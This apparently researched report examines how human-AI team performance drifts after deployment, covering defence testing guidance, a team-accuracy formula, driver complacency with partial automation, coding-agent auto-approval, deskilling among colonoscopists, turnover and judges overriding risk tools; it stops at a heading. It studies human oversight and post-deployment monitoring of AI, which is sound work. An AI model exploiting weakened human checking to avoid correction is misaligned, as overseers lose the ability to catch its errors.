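# Monitoring human-AI teams after deployment for drift in how well they work together

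## What human-AI teaming quality is, and why it needs testing after deployment

Human-AI teaming quality is how well people and an AI system together do the task an organisation has given them. It includes the results of the work and how well the people understand, rely on and correct the AI. One such team is a radiologist and the software that marks suspicious areas on scans. Another is an insurance clerk and the program whose recommendations the clerk approves or overturns. Organisations commonly test the AI before release, and some test the people together with it. A team that passes can still get worse or better after deployment, and the organisation won't know which unless it measures the team again during real work.

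Much of the vocabulary comes from defence. Human-systems integration (HSI) is the work of designing, testing and sustaining a system so that people can use it effectively and safely for their tasks. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies committee report requested by an Air Force laboratory, describes HSI as running from a system's first concept through development and into operations. By that definition, HSI includes checking on a team after deployment, but the committee found that developers of AI systems often do not follow HSI practice at all. In defence, "test and evaluation" means collecting data on how a system performs and judging those data against what the system has to do. Post-deployment test and evaluation is the same work, planned in advance and carried out on the system and its users once real use has begun.

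A concept of operations (CONOPS) is the stated plan of who uses the system, for which tasks, under what conditions and with what division of work. SEBoK's *Concept of Operations (ConOps)*, an entry in a reference work for systems engineers, follows an international standard in defining it more broadly, as an outline of an organisation's "assumptions or intent" about an operation. IEEE (1998), the engineers' professional body, says the document describes a proposed system from the users' viewpoint. A test before release examines the team that the plan assumes, so if people later work in some other way, the result no longer applies to the actual team.

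In April 2024 the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon's AI office, issued guidance on human systems integration (HSI) testing for AI-enabled systems. A notice the following month presented the HSI framework alongside three others, covering model testing, systems integration and operational testing (CDAO, 2024). CDAO uses the term human-machine teaming when a person and a machine pursue the same goal, both affect the situation, and they coordinate their actions. The radiologist and the software meet this definition because both work towards a correct diagnosis, the software's marks change where the radiologist looks, the radiologist's decision changes what happens to the patient, and the workflow sets the order in which they act. The definition does not require the software to understand its partner as a colleague would, and CDAO puts true teamwork outside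 the scope of the guidance. This was in line with Department of Defense (DoD) practice at the time. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), also written for the Air Force, observed that DoD had so far concentrated on AI that augments people rather than AI that might serve as a teammate.

The CDAO guidance is not binding. DoD's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual that took effect in December 2024, has more force because it assigns responsibilities and sets procedures for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. DoD's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for the earlier, developmental stage, lists human-systems integration, calibrated trust and human-machine teaming among the critical areas to test. Calibrated trust is trust that matches how dependable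 the system is. Trust is a belief and should be distinguished from reliance, which is acting on the AI's output. A clerk may distrust a program and still approve everything it proposes because the queue is long.

The 2022 National Academies committee lists workload, situation awareness (knowing what is going on around you), trust, mental models, communication, coordination and resilience among the things HSI testers look at, along with the quality and speed of the work. A mental model is what a user believes about how the system behaves, and the user relies on it to predict what the system will do next. The 2023 National Academies committee judges a human-AI system overall by how well the people using it perform their tasks. The system succeeds if the human and AI together beat the human alone, the AI alone, or the previous version of the combination. Drift monitoring depends on that last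 comparison, of a team with its own past. The committee also cautions that early versions of AI models often perform worse than the non-AI system they are meant to replace, so a baseline measured in the first weeks may be low.

### Teaming drift and model drift

Teaming drift is a lasting change in teaming quality, for better or worse, since the last evaluation, which serves as the baseline. Temporary changes, such as a bad fortnight with half the staff on leave or one unlucky batch of cases, do not count as drift.

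Teaming quality can change after deployment because of the people, how they use the system, or the AI itself. People gain experience, grow confident or bored, and leave, handing over to successors who never received the original training. Use can spread to tasks or conditions outside the concept of operations. The developer can update the AI, or real-world conditions can stop matching its training data. These changes also interact. For example, an update that makes the AI more accurate can still hurt the team if the remaining errors occur where users have learned not to check.

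Model drift is narrower than teaming drift. It is a change in the AI's own accuracy, usually because its inputs no longer resemble its training data. The 2022 National Academies committee, which also calls it concept drift, gives the example of a system that learned to find targets in images of one region and then has to find them in another. Model drift can cause teaming drift, but either can occur without the other.

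### Team accuracy on a yes/no task

For a task with a yes/no answer, three numbers fix how often the team is right. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, the share of cases in which its output is correct. Let *r* be the acceptance rate, the share of the AI's correct outputs that the human accepts. Let *s* be the catch rate, the share of the AI's wrong outputs that the human notices and corrects. There are two ways for the team to get a case right. Either the AI is right and the human goes along, which happens in *a·r* of all cases, or the AI is wrong and the human catches it, which happens in (1 − *a*)·*s* of them. So:

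team accuracy = *a·r* + (1 − *a*)·*s*

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, calls the two ways of failing over-reliance, when users accept incorrect advice, and under-reliance, when they reject correct advice. In the formula, the over-reliance rate is 1 − *s* and the under-reliance rate is 1 − *r*.

A hypothetical review team handles 1,000 cases a week with an AI that is right 90% of the time. At launch, the reviewers accept 98% of the AI's correct outputs and catch 60% of its wrong ones. Six months later, the AI is still as accurate, but the reviewers accept 99% of its correct outputs and catch only 40% of its wrong ones.

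| Cases per week (invented) | At launch | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, human accepts | 882 | 891 |
| AI right, human overrules it | 18 | 9 |
| AI wrong, human catches it | 60 | 40 |
| AI wrong, nobody catches it | 40 | 60 |
| Team accuracy | 94.2% | 93.1% |
| Share of AI outputs overruled | 7.8% | 4.9% |

Anyone who monitors only the AI sees 90% in both periods and concludes that nothing has changed, even though uncaught AI errors have risen from 40 to 60 a week.

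Team accuracy falls by only 1.1 points, even though uncaught errors, which the reviewers are there to prevent, rise by 50%. The fall is small partly because the reviewers also stopped overruling some correct outputs, and partly because the catch rate has little weight in overall accuracy. With *a* at 0.90, a one-point drop in the acceptance rate lowers accuracy as much as a nine-point drop in the catch rate, and the imbalance grows as the AI improves. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor way to detect that people have stopped checking, especially with a good AI, where they have most reason to stop. If an uncaught error does more harm than a needless override (a missed fraud compared with a second look at an honest claim), the real damage may be much larger than 1.1 points suggests. The AI alone would score 90%. The reviewers added 4.2 points to that at launch and add 3.1 now, so their contribution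 has fallen by about a quarter.

The opposite can also happen. Suppose the AI's accuracy slips to 87%, and the reviewers notice a problem and begin to catch 69% of its errors while still accepting 98% of its correct answers. Team accuracy stays at 94.2%. The model would have drifted without hurting the team's results, though the reviewers would be working harder.

The share of outputs overruled, in the bottom row of the table, reveals very little on its own about how well the team works, although it appeals to managers because they can compute it without knowing the right answer to any case. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes a case in which the AI is right 66.7% of the time and people follow 66.7% of its recommendations. Team accuracy can then be anywhere from 33.3%, if people override only correct recommendations,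 to 100%, if they override only wrong ones. The invented team's override share fell from 7.8% to 4.9% because the reviewers became less watchful. It would have fallen to the same figure if the reviewers had not changed and the AI's accuracy had improved from 90% to 95%, but team accuracy would then have risen to 96.1%.

Measured rates can be much worse than the invented ones. In an experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw a model's two candidate answers to questions on which the model had low confidence. They adopted the AI's suggestion 77.0% of the time when the model was right and 61.0% of the time when it was wrong, so they had only a limited ability to tell good suggestions from bad ones. Compared with the baseline condition, seeing the candidate answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on items the model got right and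 by 5.3 points on items it got wrong, though the second gain was not statistically significant. The figures are no guide to an ordinary caseload because the questions were deliberately hard (the model failed on 76 of the 122). A single experiment also cannot show change over months.

They do show a limit of the formula, though. Participants who rejected a wrong suggestion then answered correctly only 28.9% of the time. Rejecting a wrong answer is enough to correct it only when there are two possible answers. With more than two, people can notice an error and still fail to fix it, so a tester has to count noticing and fixing separately.

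### The argument for testing after deployment

Software engineers call moving tests earlier in development "shifting left". CDAO argues for a "shift right", towards testing that continues after a system reaches its users. The argument rests on four premises, some stronger than others.

One reason to test after deployment is that nobody can test every condition beforehand. The 2023 National Academies committee makes this point about data: the real world is varied and keeps changing, data on rare events are hard to gather, and data on events that have not yet happened exist only in simulations. The 2022 committee describes a study by Beede and colleagues of a deep-learning system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. The system was about as accurate as human specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand, for reasons to do with the clinics'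 surroundings and organisation that emerged only in the field. The case is strong evidence for testing in real surroundings but weaker evidence for testing after deployment, since a field trial before launch could have found the same problems. Beede's team indeed recommended field research before and alongside the technical evaluation.

Updates can also change an AI system after deployment. The 2022 National Academies committee calls constant code updates a necessary by-product of modern software development and warns that seemingly small changes can have unexpected effects. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that a clinical system changes when its model, instructions or tools change, or when the record templates it reads do. A hospital may therefore alter the AI's behaviour by redesigning a form, even if the developer has changed nothing. Taken alone,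 though, the fact that systems are updated mostly supports testing *before* each release. The 2022 committee asks for user testing before every software update, especially when the update alters what users see or how the system behaves. It also wants facilities for routine post-deployment testing with people in the loop whenever the software or its environment changes in a meaningful way, though it does not define "meaningful".

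CDAO's third premise is that the people in a test differ from experienced users in the field. Test participants have typically used the system for hours or days, while field users have used it for months and formed habits and opinions about when to check it. The 2023 National Academies committee also expects the machine to take over more of the work as people's confidence in it grows. A trial with newcomers therefore cannot show how experienced users will behave. Even a year-long test would show this only if participants had the real workload, colleagues and consequences of mistakes, and that would make it a deployment.

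The last premise is that people take time to invent new uses for a tool. These include off-label uses, which the tool's designers never planned, and testers cannot write a test for a use that no one has thought of yet.

Experience and invention are the strongest of the four reasons for testing after deployment, because no amount of extra effort before release can supply them. Incomplete coverage and frequent updates make such testing more urgent, but an organisation with enough money could address much of both through better field trials and a test before every release. If all four premises hold, some facts about a team can be observed only after deployment. Whether teams change often or by much is a separate, empirical question.

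The 2023 committee concluded that developers should develop measures of performance and effectiveness during design, including measures of user trust and justified confidence, and that assessment should continue after deployment. It also found that the Department of the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for developing and assessing such measures.

### Whether model monitoring and incident reports suffice

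A team can change after deployment in ways no earlier test could show, but it does not follow that detecting the change requires a test. Ordinary operation may reveal the problem. Many organisations already track their model's accuracy, which would reveal whether the AI had got worse. Many also collect incident reports, which would reveal whether the people had got worse, because their errors would reach customers or patients and somebody would complain. Neither practice requires taking staff away from their work for an exercise.

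Monitoring the model alone cannot show how well the team works, because AI accuracy is only one of the three numbers in the formula. The position paper *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) points out that standalone evaluation answers a different question from team evaluation. The paper does not propose dropping standalone evaluation. It grants that a self-driving car needs thorough testing by itself, but notes that the system on the road includes drivers who must take over when the car reaches its limits.

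A worse problem is that measuring a deployed AI's accuracy requires knowing the right answers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), quotes other researchers as saying that such answers are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable" after deployment. An organisation without them may instead count each user override as an AI error. For the invented review team, that would put the AI's error rate at 7.8% at launch and 4.9% six months later, so the reviewers' lapse would look like an improvement in the AI.

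Incident reports are weak for a different reason, which is that an uncaught error has already got past the person best placed to notice it. Suppose one in twenty of the review team's uncaught errors eventually comes back as a reported incident. The team's average would then rise from two reports a week to three, and few managers would see a trend in that. Participants in the NIST workshops complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Rao and colleagues repeat a question from the literature about harm that is spread over thousands of people and may be invisible in any single case. A small rise in wrong decisions across a large caseload closely fits that description.

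At Penda Health, which runs primary-care clinics in Kenya, a team measure caught a problem that the other two would have missed. Penda gave its clinicians a tool called AI Consult, which reviews their notes and returns a green, yellow or red signal. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how Penda tracked the tool's use, partly through the "left in red" rate, the share of patient visits in which the tool's last signal in any category was still red. For comparison, Penda also ran the tool silently for clinicians who could not see its output. In the first month of the pilot, clinicians with the tool left only slightly fewer visits in red than clinicians without it. The signals were reaching people who were not acting on them. Checking the signals' quality would not have revealed this, and no one had a reason to file an incident report about it. When Penda showed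 clinicians how they compared with their peers, many were surprised.

The case shows a shortfall at the start, not a later decline, so it is not an example of drift. The left-in-red rate is also closer to an acceptance rate than to a catch rate, because it does not distinguish clinicians who ignored a good warning from those who rightly dismissed a bad one.

The objection holds in some settings. If people accept whatever the AI proposes, then *r* is 1, *s* is 0, and the formula reduces to *a*, so monitoring the model is enough to monitor the team. Special tests would also add little where the true outcome of every case arrives quickly and someone records it with the AI's proposal and the human's decision, because all three numbers can then be calculated from ordinary records.

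It also matters how much an organisation counts as "model monitoring". *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) sets out a framework for human oversight, with an example from clinical work. Overseers review clusters of clinician overrides and the time people take to process the AI's output, as well as the AI's performance figures and incident reports. They must then consider whether a problem stems from model drift or from something else, such as an interface that makes misuse likely, a heavy workload or too little training. A hospital that does all this has started to monitor the team, which goes well beyond the two arrangements in the objection.

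How many organisations do anything of the sort is hard to say, but the NIST report gives some idea of where attention goes. Its authors, at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, sort the monitoring of deployed AI into six categories:

- functionality, or whether the system continues to work as intended
- operational, or whether it maintains consistent service across its infrastructure
- human factors, which covers the interactions between people and the system
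- security against attacks and misuse
- compliance with laws, standards and guidelines
- large-scale impacts, or whether the system promotes human flourishing

They conclude that the evidence "could signal that human-factors monitoring is relatively underexplored". They are right to hedge, because the evidence comes from a review of 87 papers and three workshops in April and May 2025, with 33 federal specialists at one, 26 outside experts at another and 157 people at a larger meeting. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks from notes, not recordings. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the papers' content, and covered a wider range of unsolved problems than the other categories did.

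The second of these observations is weak, since the report lists six problems under human factors and five under functionality. The mismatch between discussion and literature is more informative, because it suggests that practitioners run into questions the papers do not cover. But the search for papers started from a handful on post-deployment monitoring that the Center's own experts had picked, and it grew by following citations and taking suggestions from participants. Such a search can easily miss older work on how people use automation, most of which doesn't use the term "AI monitoring". Rao and colleagues relay a warning that useful methods may exist in research "that is simply framed differently". The mismatch is therefore better read as a sign that the AI-monitoring field pays too little attention to these questions than as proof that nobody knows how to study them.

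NIST's category also differs slightly from teaming quality. Its definition covers whether the system is transparent to people and produces high-quality outputs, and a team could meet both conditions while its catch rate fell. The report does illustrate the category with a participant's remark that mentions the joint performance of people and AI over time. Another participant wanted to know how to document "interpretive drift", the way users change their behaviour through using these systems. This is nearly the same as the human part of teaming drift, and the report lists it as a gap.

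## How people change as they work with an AI system

A human-AI team's performance can change because the people change, even when the AI and the task stay the same. People may check less after a run of good results, carry trust from one kind of case to another, lose skills they no longer practise, or leave and hand over to colleagues who have never worked without the AI. They may also stop using it. Each of these changes the acceptance rate *r* for the AI's correct outputs, the catch rate *s* for its wrong ones, or both. The main field studies recorded things that are easier to observe, such as where a driver's hands were or how many polyps a doctor found, so working out what each study implies for *r* and *s* takes some care.

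### Less checking after good results

A reviewer who starts out checking every output finds that most checks turn up nothing. Checking comes to seem less worthwhile, so the reviewer begins to skim outputs and later to skip checks. The catch rate falls because wrong outputs go through unexamined. The acceptance rate holds steady or rises a little, because a reviewer who rarely looks closely also rarely overrules a correct output by mistake.

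Some reduction in checking is sensible. Suppose a careful check costs $5 of staff time, finds 60% of errors and saves $200 for each error it finds. Checking is then worth the cost only if the AI's error rate is above about 4.2% ($5 ÷ (0.6 × $200)). If the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, a $5 check saves only $2.40 on average. People would then be right to check less, even though their catch rate would fall. Complacency means checking less than the error rate and the cost of an error justify.

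Reviewers easily become complacent because they learn the error rate from a small and biased sample. If an AI is wrong in 10% of cases, about one reviewer in eight will see no errors in their first 20 cases. The bias grows as reviewers check less, because they know only about the errors they find. The hypothetical review team described earlier caught 60 errors per 1,000 cases at launch and 40 six months later. To those reviewers, the AI's error rate seemed to have fallen from 6% to 4%, just below the level at which checking is worth the effort, although the true rate was 10% throughout. Learning about the errors they missed would correct this impression, but in many jobs reviewers find out late or never.

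#### Drivers with partial automation

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied how drivers change as they get used to partial automation. For *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Reagan, Teoh and colleagues lent ten volunteers a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car had adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and distance, and Pilot Assist, which also steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane. The driver remains responsible and must take over when the system errs. In IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, Reagan says that after a month drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement with Pilot Assist as at the start.

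*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to three groups with a total of 29 drivers. Group A consists of the original ten, so only groups B and C are new evidence. Analysts coded video of driving on motorways and similar roads second by second, noting when drivers were handling a phone, the car's controls, food or another object, and when they had both hands off the wheel. The table compares the first two weeks with the last two.

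| Group | Hours with Pilot Assist | Time distracted with Pilot Assist | Time distracted in manual driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 1.6 → 1.0 | 5.7% → 18.8% | 12.1% → 16.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 2.4 → 0.6 | 7.4% → 24.7% | 12.8% → 9.6% |
| C (9 drivers) | 18.0 → 7.9 | 31.8% → 33.7% | 15.2% → 18.7% |

Drivers in Groups A and B fit the account of complacency. At first they were more attentive with Pilot Assist than without it, but then their distraction with it more than tripled. In the last two weeks, Group A's drivers also had both hands off the wheel for 6.2% of their time with Pilot Assist, up from 0.5%. Group C's drivers did not show this drift, since they were distracted about a third of the time from the beginning.

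These percentages come from very little driving. Group B's 24.7% represents about nine minutes of distraction across ten people, and group A's 18.8% represents about eleven minutes. Group A's rise in hands-off driving was statistically significant, but its rise in overall distraction was not. Groups A and C also became more distracted when driving manually, which suggests that the drivers were partly getting used to the car or the cameras.

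The three groups also differed in more than their drivers. Volvo dealers updated the cars' software before group B started and again before group C did. Group C's members drove more than twice as much in total, and the researchers had recruited them by a different rule. Group C's training stressed the benefits of the automation, while training for groups A and B stressed its limits. The trial can't separate the effect of training from that of the other differences, so it doesn't show that a warning about limits keeps people careful for two weeks and then fades. Reagan says in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* that the team "couldn't say for sure" whether the software changes explained the differences. The change within a group is better evidence than the differences between groups, because no update arrived during a group's trial.

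The trial did not measure *s*, because no one counted how often Pilot Assist made a mistake or how often a driver corrected it. But a driver who is looking at a phone is less able to catch an error. Reagan and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Schwarz and colleagues in which drivers took up other tasks and then failed to recover from an unexpected failure of the automation, despite instructions to watch for one. The catch rate therefore probably fell. It is harder to say whether the drivers were in more danger. Reagan and colleagues call it unclear whether people are safer with partial automation than without it, since the car's support may not outweigh the added distraction.

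#### Users of a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on a far larger population, users of the AI company's coding agent, Claude Code, which carries out software tasks by editing files and running commands. By default, users must approve each action, but they can let the agent proceed without asking. Users with fewer than 50 sessions chose full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, on about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

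Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users check each action in advance, so they have little need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong, so in Anthropic's view they "aren't necessarily abnegating oversight".

That is plausible, and it usefully warns against treating a high approval rate as proof of overreliance, but the figures can't establish it. Auto-approval lets through right and wrong actions alike, so at the approval step *r* goes to 1 and *s* to 0. Whether later interruptions make up for this depends on how many wrong actions they stop, and Anthropic had no measure of which actions were wrong. It used its own model, Claude, to classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. About 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came when the agent was slow,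 hanging or doing too much, and in 7% the user had received enough help to carry on alone. The interruption rate is therefore a poor measure of the catch rate. Auto-approval would also cause some rise in interruptions by itself, because users who approve each action can refuse a bad one instead of interrupting.

Another weakness of the comparison by experience is that the heaviest users may have been more willing to auto-approve from their first week. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published its results five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Anthropic also released new models during the period, so the agent changed too.

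Anthropic's figures for its own staff come closer to showing justified reliance. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. A well-calibrated team would intervene less as the AI succeeded more often, because there would be less to correct. Interventions would also fall if the team had become careless at the same time, so the intervention count has to be accompanied by the success rate.

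### Trust carried from one condition to another

People tend to form one overall impression of an AI from the cases they see most often, then apply it to cases where the AI is better or worse. Suppose an AI gets 98% of routine insurance claims right but only 80% of unusual ones, and 900 of every 1,000 claims are routine. It makes 18 errors on the routine claims and 20 on the unusual ones. Its overall error rate is 3.8%, below the 4.2% at which checking becomes worthwhile in the earlier example, so a reviewer who judges by the average will stop checking. Skipping the check is reasonable for routine claims but a serious mistake for unusual ones, where one output in five is wrong. The reviewer will catch fewer errors in the unusual claims, which are a tenth of the caseload but produce more than half the errors.

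This can happen even if the reviewer's training covered the difference. Over months of routine claims, the reviewer keeps seeing good results and gets few reminders of a first-week lesson about unusual claims.

Distrust also carries over. A reviewer who first used the AI on a batch of unusual claims may keep second-guessing it on routine ones, which lowers *r* there and wastes time.

Some people do distinguish between easier and harder conditions. Reagan and colleagues describe work by McDonnell and colleagues, who tested the same drivers before and after about six weeks with partly automated cars. With the automation on, the drivers' workload was lower at the second test, but only on the simpler motorway. They seem to have relaxed only where the road allowed it, as well-calibrated drivers should. However, workload is only an indirect sign of attention. Motorway traffic is also easy to see,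 whereas someone reviewing an insurance claim may not notice that it is unusual until they have read it carefully.

### Skills and training that fade

Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. When the AI does the hard part of a task, the person gets less practice at it, and nobody notices the loss as long as the AI is right. When the AI is wrong, a deskilled person checks its output but misses the error, which lowers *s* just as a complacent person's failure to check does. The acceptance rate probably rises, since people who doubt their own judgement have less reason to overrule the AI. People also forget the AI's particular weaknesses if they rarely encounter them. A user who meets a known fault once a year may no longer recognise it, so the catch rate drops first for the rarest faults.

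Direct evidence is scarce. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, identifies just one study that tested whether clinicians' performance without AI declines after they have worked with it.

#### The Polish colonoscopy study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined records from four Polish endoscopy centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks suspected polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. As part of a randomised trial, the software was on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the software arrived with examinations from the days it was off in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction,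 to give the doctors time to get used to the software. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

The outcome was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) or a cancer. It fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop persisted when the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas (the kind that matters most) found per examination did not change.

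The detection rate without AI is only an indirect measure of the catch rate. When the software misses a polyp, the doctor has to find it unaided, so a doctor who has become worse at unaided detection will probably catch fewer of the software's misses. But the polyps that software misses may not be typical, and the study did not look at them separately.

AI may not have caused the decline. Only the use of AI on days in the later period was randomised, so other differences between the earlier and later periods could explain it. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the data rose from 795 to 1,382, and doctors may find less when they are rushed, whether or not they have used AI. The two centres with the highest detection rates beforehand also had the largest falls.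 This could be regression to the mean, where unusually high rates tend to be followed by rates closer to the average.

Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge all of these problems. They answer that experienced doctors' skills are unlikely to change much on their own in such a short time. They also note that the later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, so the rate should have risen. The later patients were also slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but the statistical model adjusts for both differences. The researchers could not adjust for how rushed the doctors were, and they had no data on how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also cautioned against blaming AI alone, in a comment for Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). Similar clinics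 that did not adopt AI during the same months would have made a much better comparison.

In the later period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on days with AI. That was 2.9 points more than on days without it but 3.1 points fewer than before the clinics introduced AI, though the latter difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points, so one would have expected the rate on AI days to be well above the old rate. The doctors may have become less attentive on all days, or busier clinics or different patients may have lowered both rates, in which case AI had little to do with the decline.

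The results of testing a deployed team therefore depend on the baseline. The software appears to help when AI days are compared with AI-off days in the later period, but not when they are compared with the period before the software. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that many trials overstate the benefit of AI because using it has already worsened the participating doctors' unaided work.

#### Lost skill or a temporary habit

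Even if AI did cause the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They were switching between days with AI and days without it, and may have carried a relaxed way of looking from the AI days into the others. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI was on, and another in which physicians reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. Such a habit should wear off once AI is permanently removed, whereas a lost skill should take practice to recover.

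In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) compared how often doctors found polyps before, during and after a period of using AI. Between 2021 and 2025, 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics carried out 5,013 colonoscopies across the three periods. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. For the seven less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% afterwards. In a statistical model that adjusts for which doctor did each examination, the less experienced doctors' final rate was about the same as their first.

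Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary and disappear after the AI is withdrawn. Yuichi Mori is an author of both their study and the Polish one, so this suggestion comes partly from within the Polish team. It fits both results, but the Norwegian data also fit less reassuring explanations. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall in detection rate from 28% to about 23%. Their detection rate did not improve while the AI was on, and some doctors found its sound signal disturbing, so the experienced doctors may have relied on the AI too little to lose skill. Pedersen and colleagues also counted only polyps of 5 mm or more, so they would have missed a decline in finding smaller ones.

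Pedersen and colleagues discuss another study, by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not fall over the three years after it was introduced. In that time, doctors may have improved for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill. The Polish study's short window leaves less time for ordinary learning, but a single disruption, such as the suspended screening programme, could distort its results more.

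Doctors' unaided performance may drop during the period when they use AI, but there is no good evidence yet that the drop lasts. These findings come from studies of one task, in which doctors still handled the instrument and inspected the bowel themselves. An AI that takes over a whole task leaves people with much less practice, so it could harm their skills more than these studies suggest.

### Staff turnover

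Turnover can also cause a team to drift, even if no individual changes how they work. Suppose ten reviewers share the cases equally and each catches 60% of the AI's errors. Three of them leave, and their replacements, who have only ever done the job with the AI, catch 40%. The team's catch rate falls to 54%. The acceptance rate probably rises, since the newcomers have no experience of working unaided to compare with the AI's answers. If they learned the work from colleagues instead of through the original training, they will also have picked up their colleagues' shortcuts.

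The little evidence from colonoscopy points against the assumption that newcomers catch less. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared doctors who had trained with detection software with doctors who had trained conventionally. They concluded that training with AI improved the doctors' later work, but they studied only six doctors, who could have differed for other reasons. In Norway, Pedersen and colleagues found that less experienced doctors detected polyps in more patients than their seniors did, even before using AI. The less experienced doctors may have inspected more carefully or overestimated the size of what they saw. Each had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study, so they had all worked unaided.

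A study like the Polish one is impossible with people who have never worked unaided, because they have no earlier unaided work to compare with. A tester can still ask them to do some cases without the AI and compare their results with those of colleagues or with records of earlier staff.

Newcomers can also hide a change in the people who stay. In Anthropic's data, the typical Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months, even though users appear to give the agent more freedom as they gain experience. Anthropic attributes this to the product's fast growth, since new users are more cautious. For example, if existing users went from auto-approving 20% of their sessions to 40%, and an equal number of newcomers auto-approved 20%, the average would be 30%. A manager who looked only at the average would see half the change among existing users.

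### Drift towards disuse

People may overrule an AI more often, or stop consulting it, because they find its advice inconvenient, disagree with it or lose interest after the campaign that introduced it ends. The acceptance rate then falls. The catch rate may rise, because people who ignore the AI also avoid its mistakes when their own judgement is right. If the AI is accurate, ignoring it usually does more harm than good, because many more of its outputs are right than wrong.

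The clearest case comes from Kentucky, where judges get a score from a risk assessment tool when deciding whether to keep a defendant in jail until trial. The score estimates, from past cases, how likely the defendant is to miss court or commit a new offence if released. These tools are much simpler than modern AI, but they raise the same question of whether people follow the advice. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson noted that there was "virtually no evidence" on how their use affected jailing, crime or racial disparities, and studied what happened when Kentucky made the tools mandatory.

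The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the change, and rose more for defendants the tool rated low or moderate risk. By the start of 2016, more than half of the increase had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept. Ashley Spalding, research director at the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, also said judges were overriding the tool.

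The Kentucky figures cover a whole state's courts over years rather than weeks. But they measure how often judges released defendants, not how often judges followed the tool. The release rate could have fallen because judges overrode the tool more often, because the mix of charges changed, or because judges came under public pressure to be stricter. Telling these apart would require a record of each score and each decision, though Spalding's account makes overriding the more likely explanation.

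It is hard to know whether the judges were wrong to override the scores. If a judge detains a defendant, no one finds out whether that person would have come back to court, so the score cannot be checked in those cases. The judges may have learned where the tool misleads, or they may have returned to old habits. Either way, the result disappointed reformers who wanted fewer people in jail. In a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) argue that the effects of such tools "depend crucially on how judges use them".

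Disuse and complacency can occur at the same time. In the driving trial, all three groups spent fewer hours with Pilot Assist in the last two weeks than in the first two. Reagan and colleagues think some drivers tried the system cautiously, then decided to stop using it. If so, the later figures come mainly from the drivers who trusted it most. Average distraction with Pilot Assist could then rise even if no individual driver became more distracted.

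## How actual use departs from the concept of operations

A team can drift even if its members stay skilled and careful and nobody updates the AI, because the work changes. The concept of operations describes the expected work, including the division of tasks between people and machines (the function allocation). After launch, managers add tasks, customers send more cases, and users find quicker ways to get through them.

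### Changes in the work and their effects

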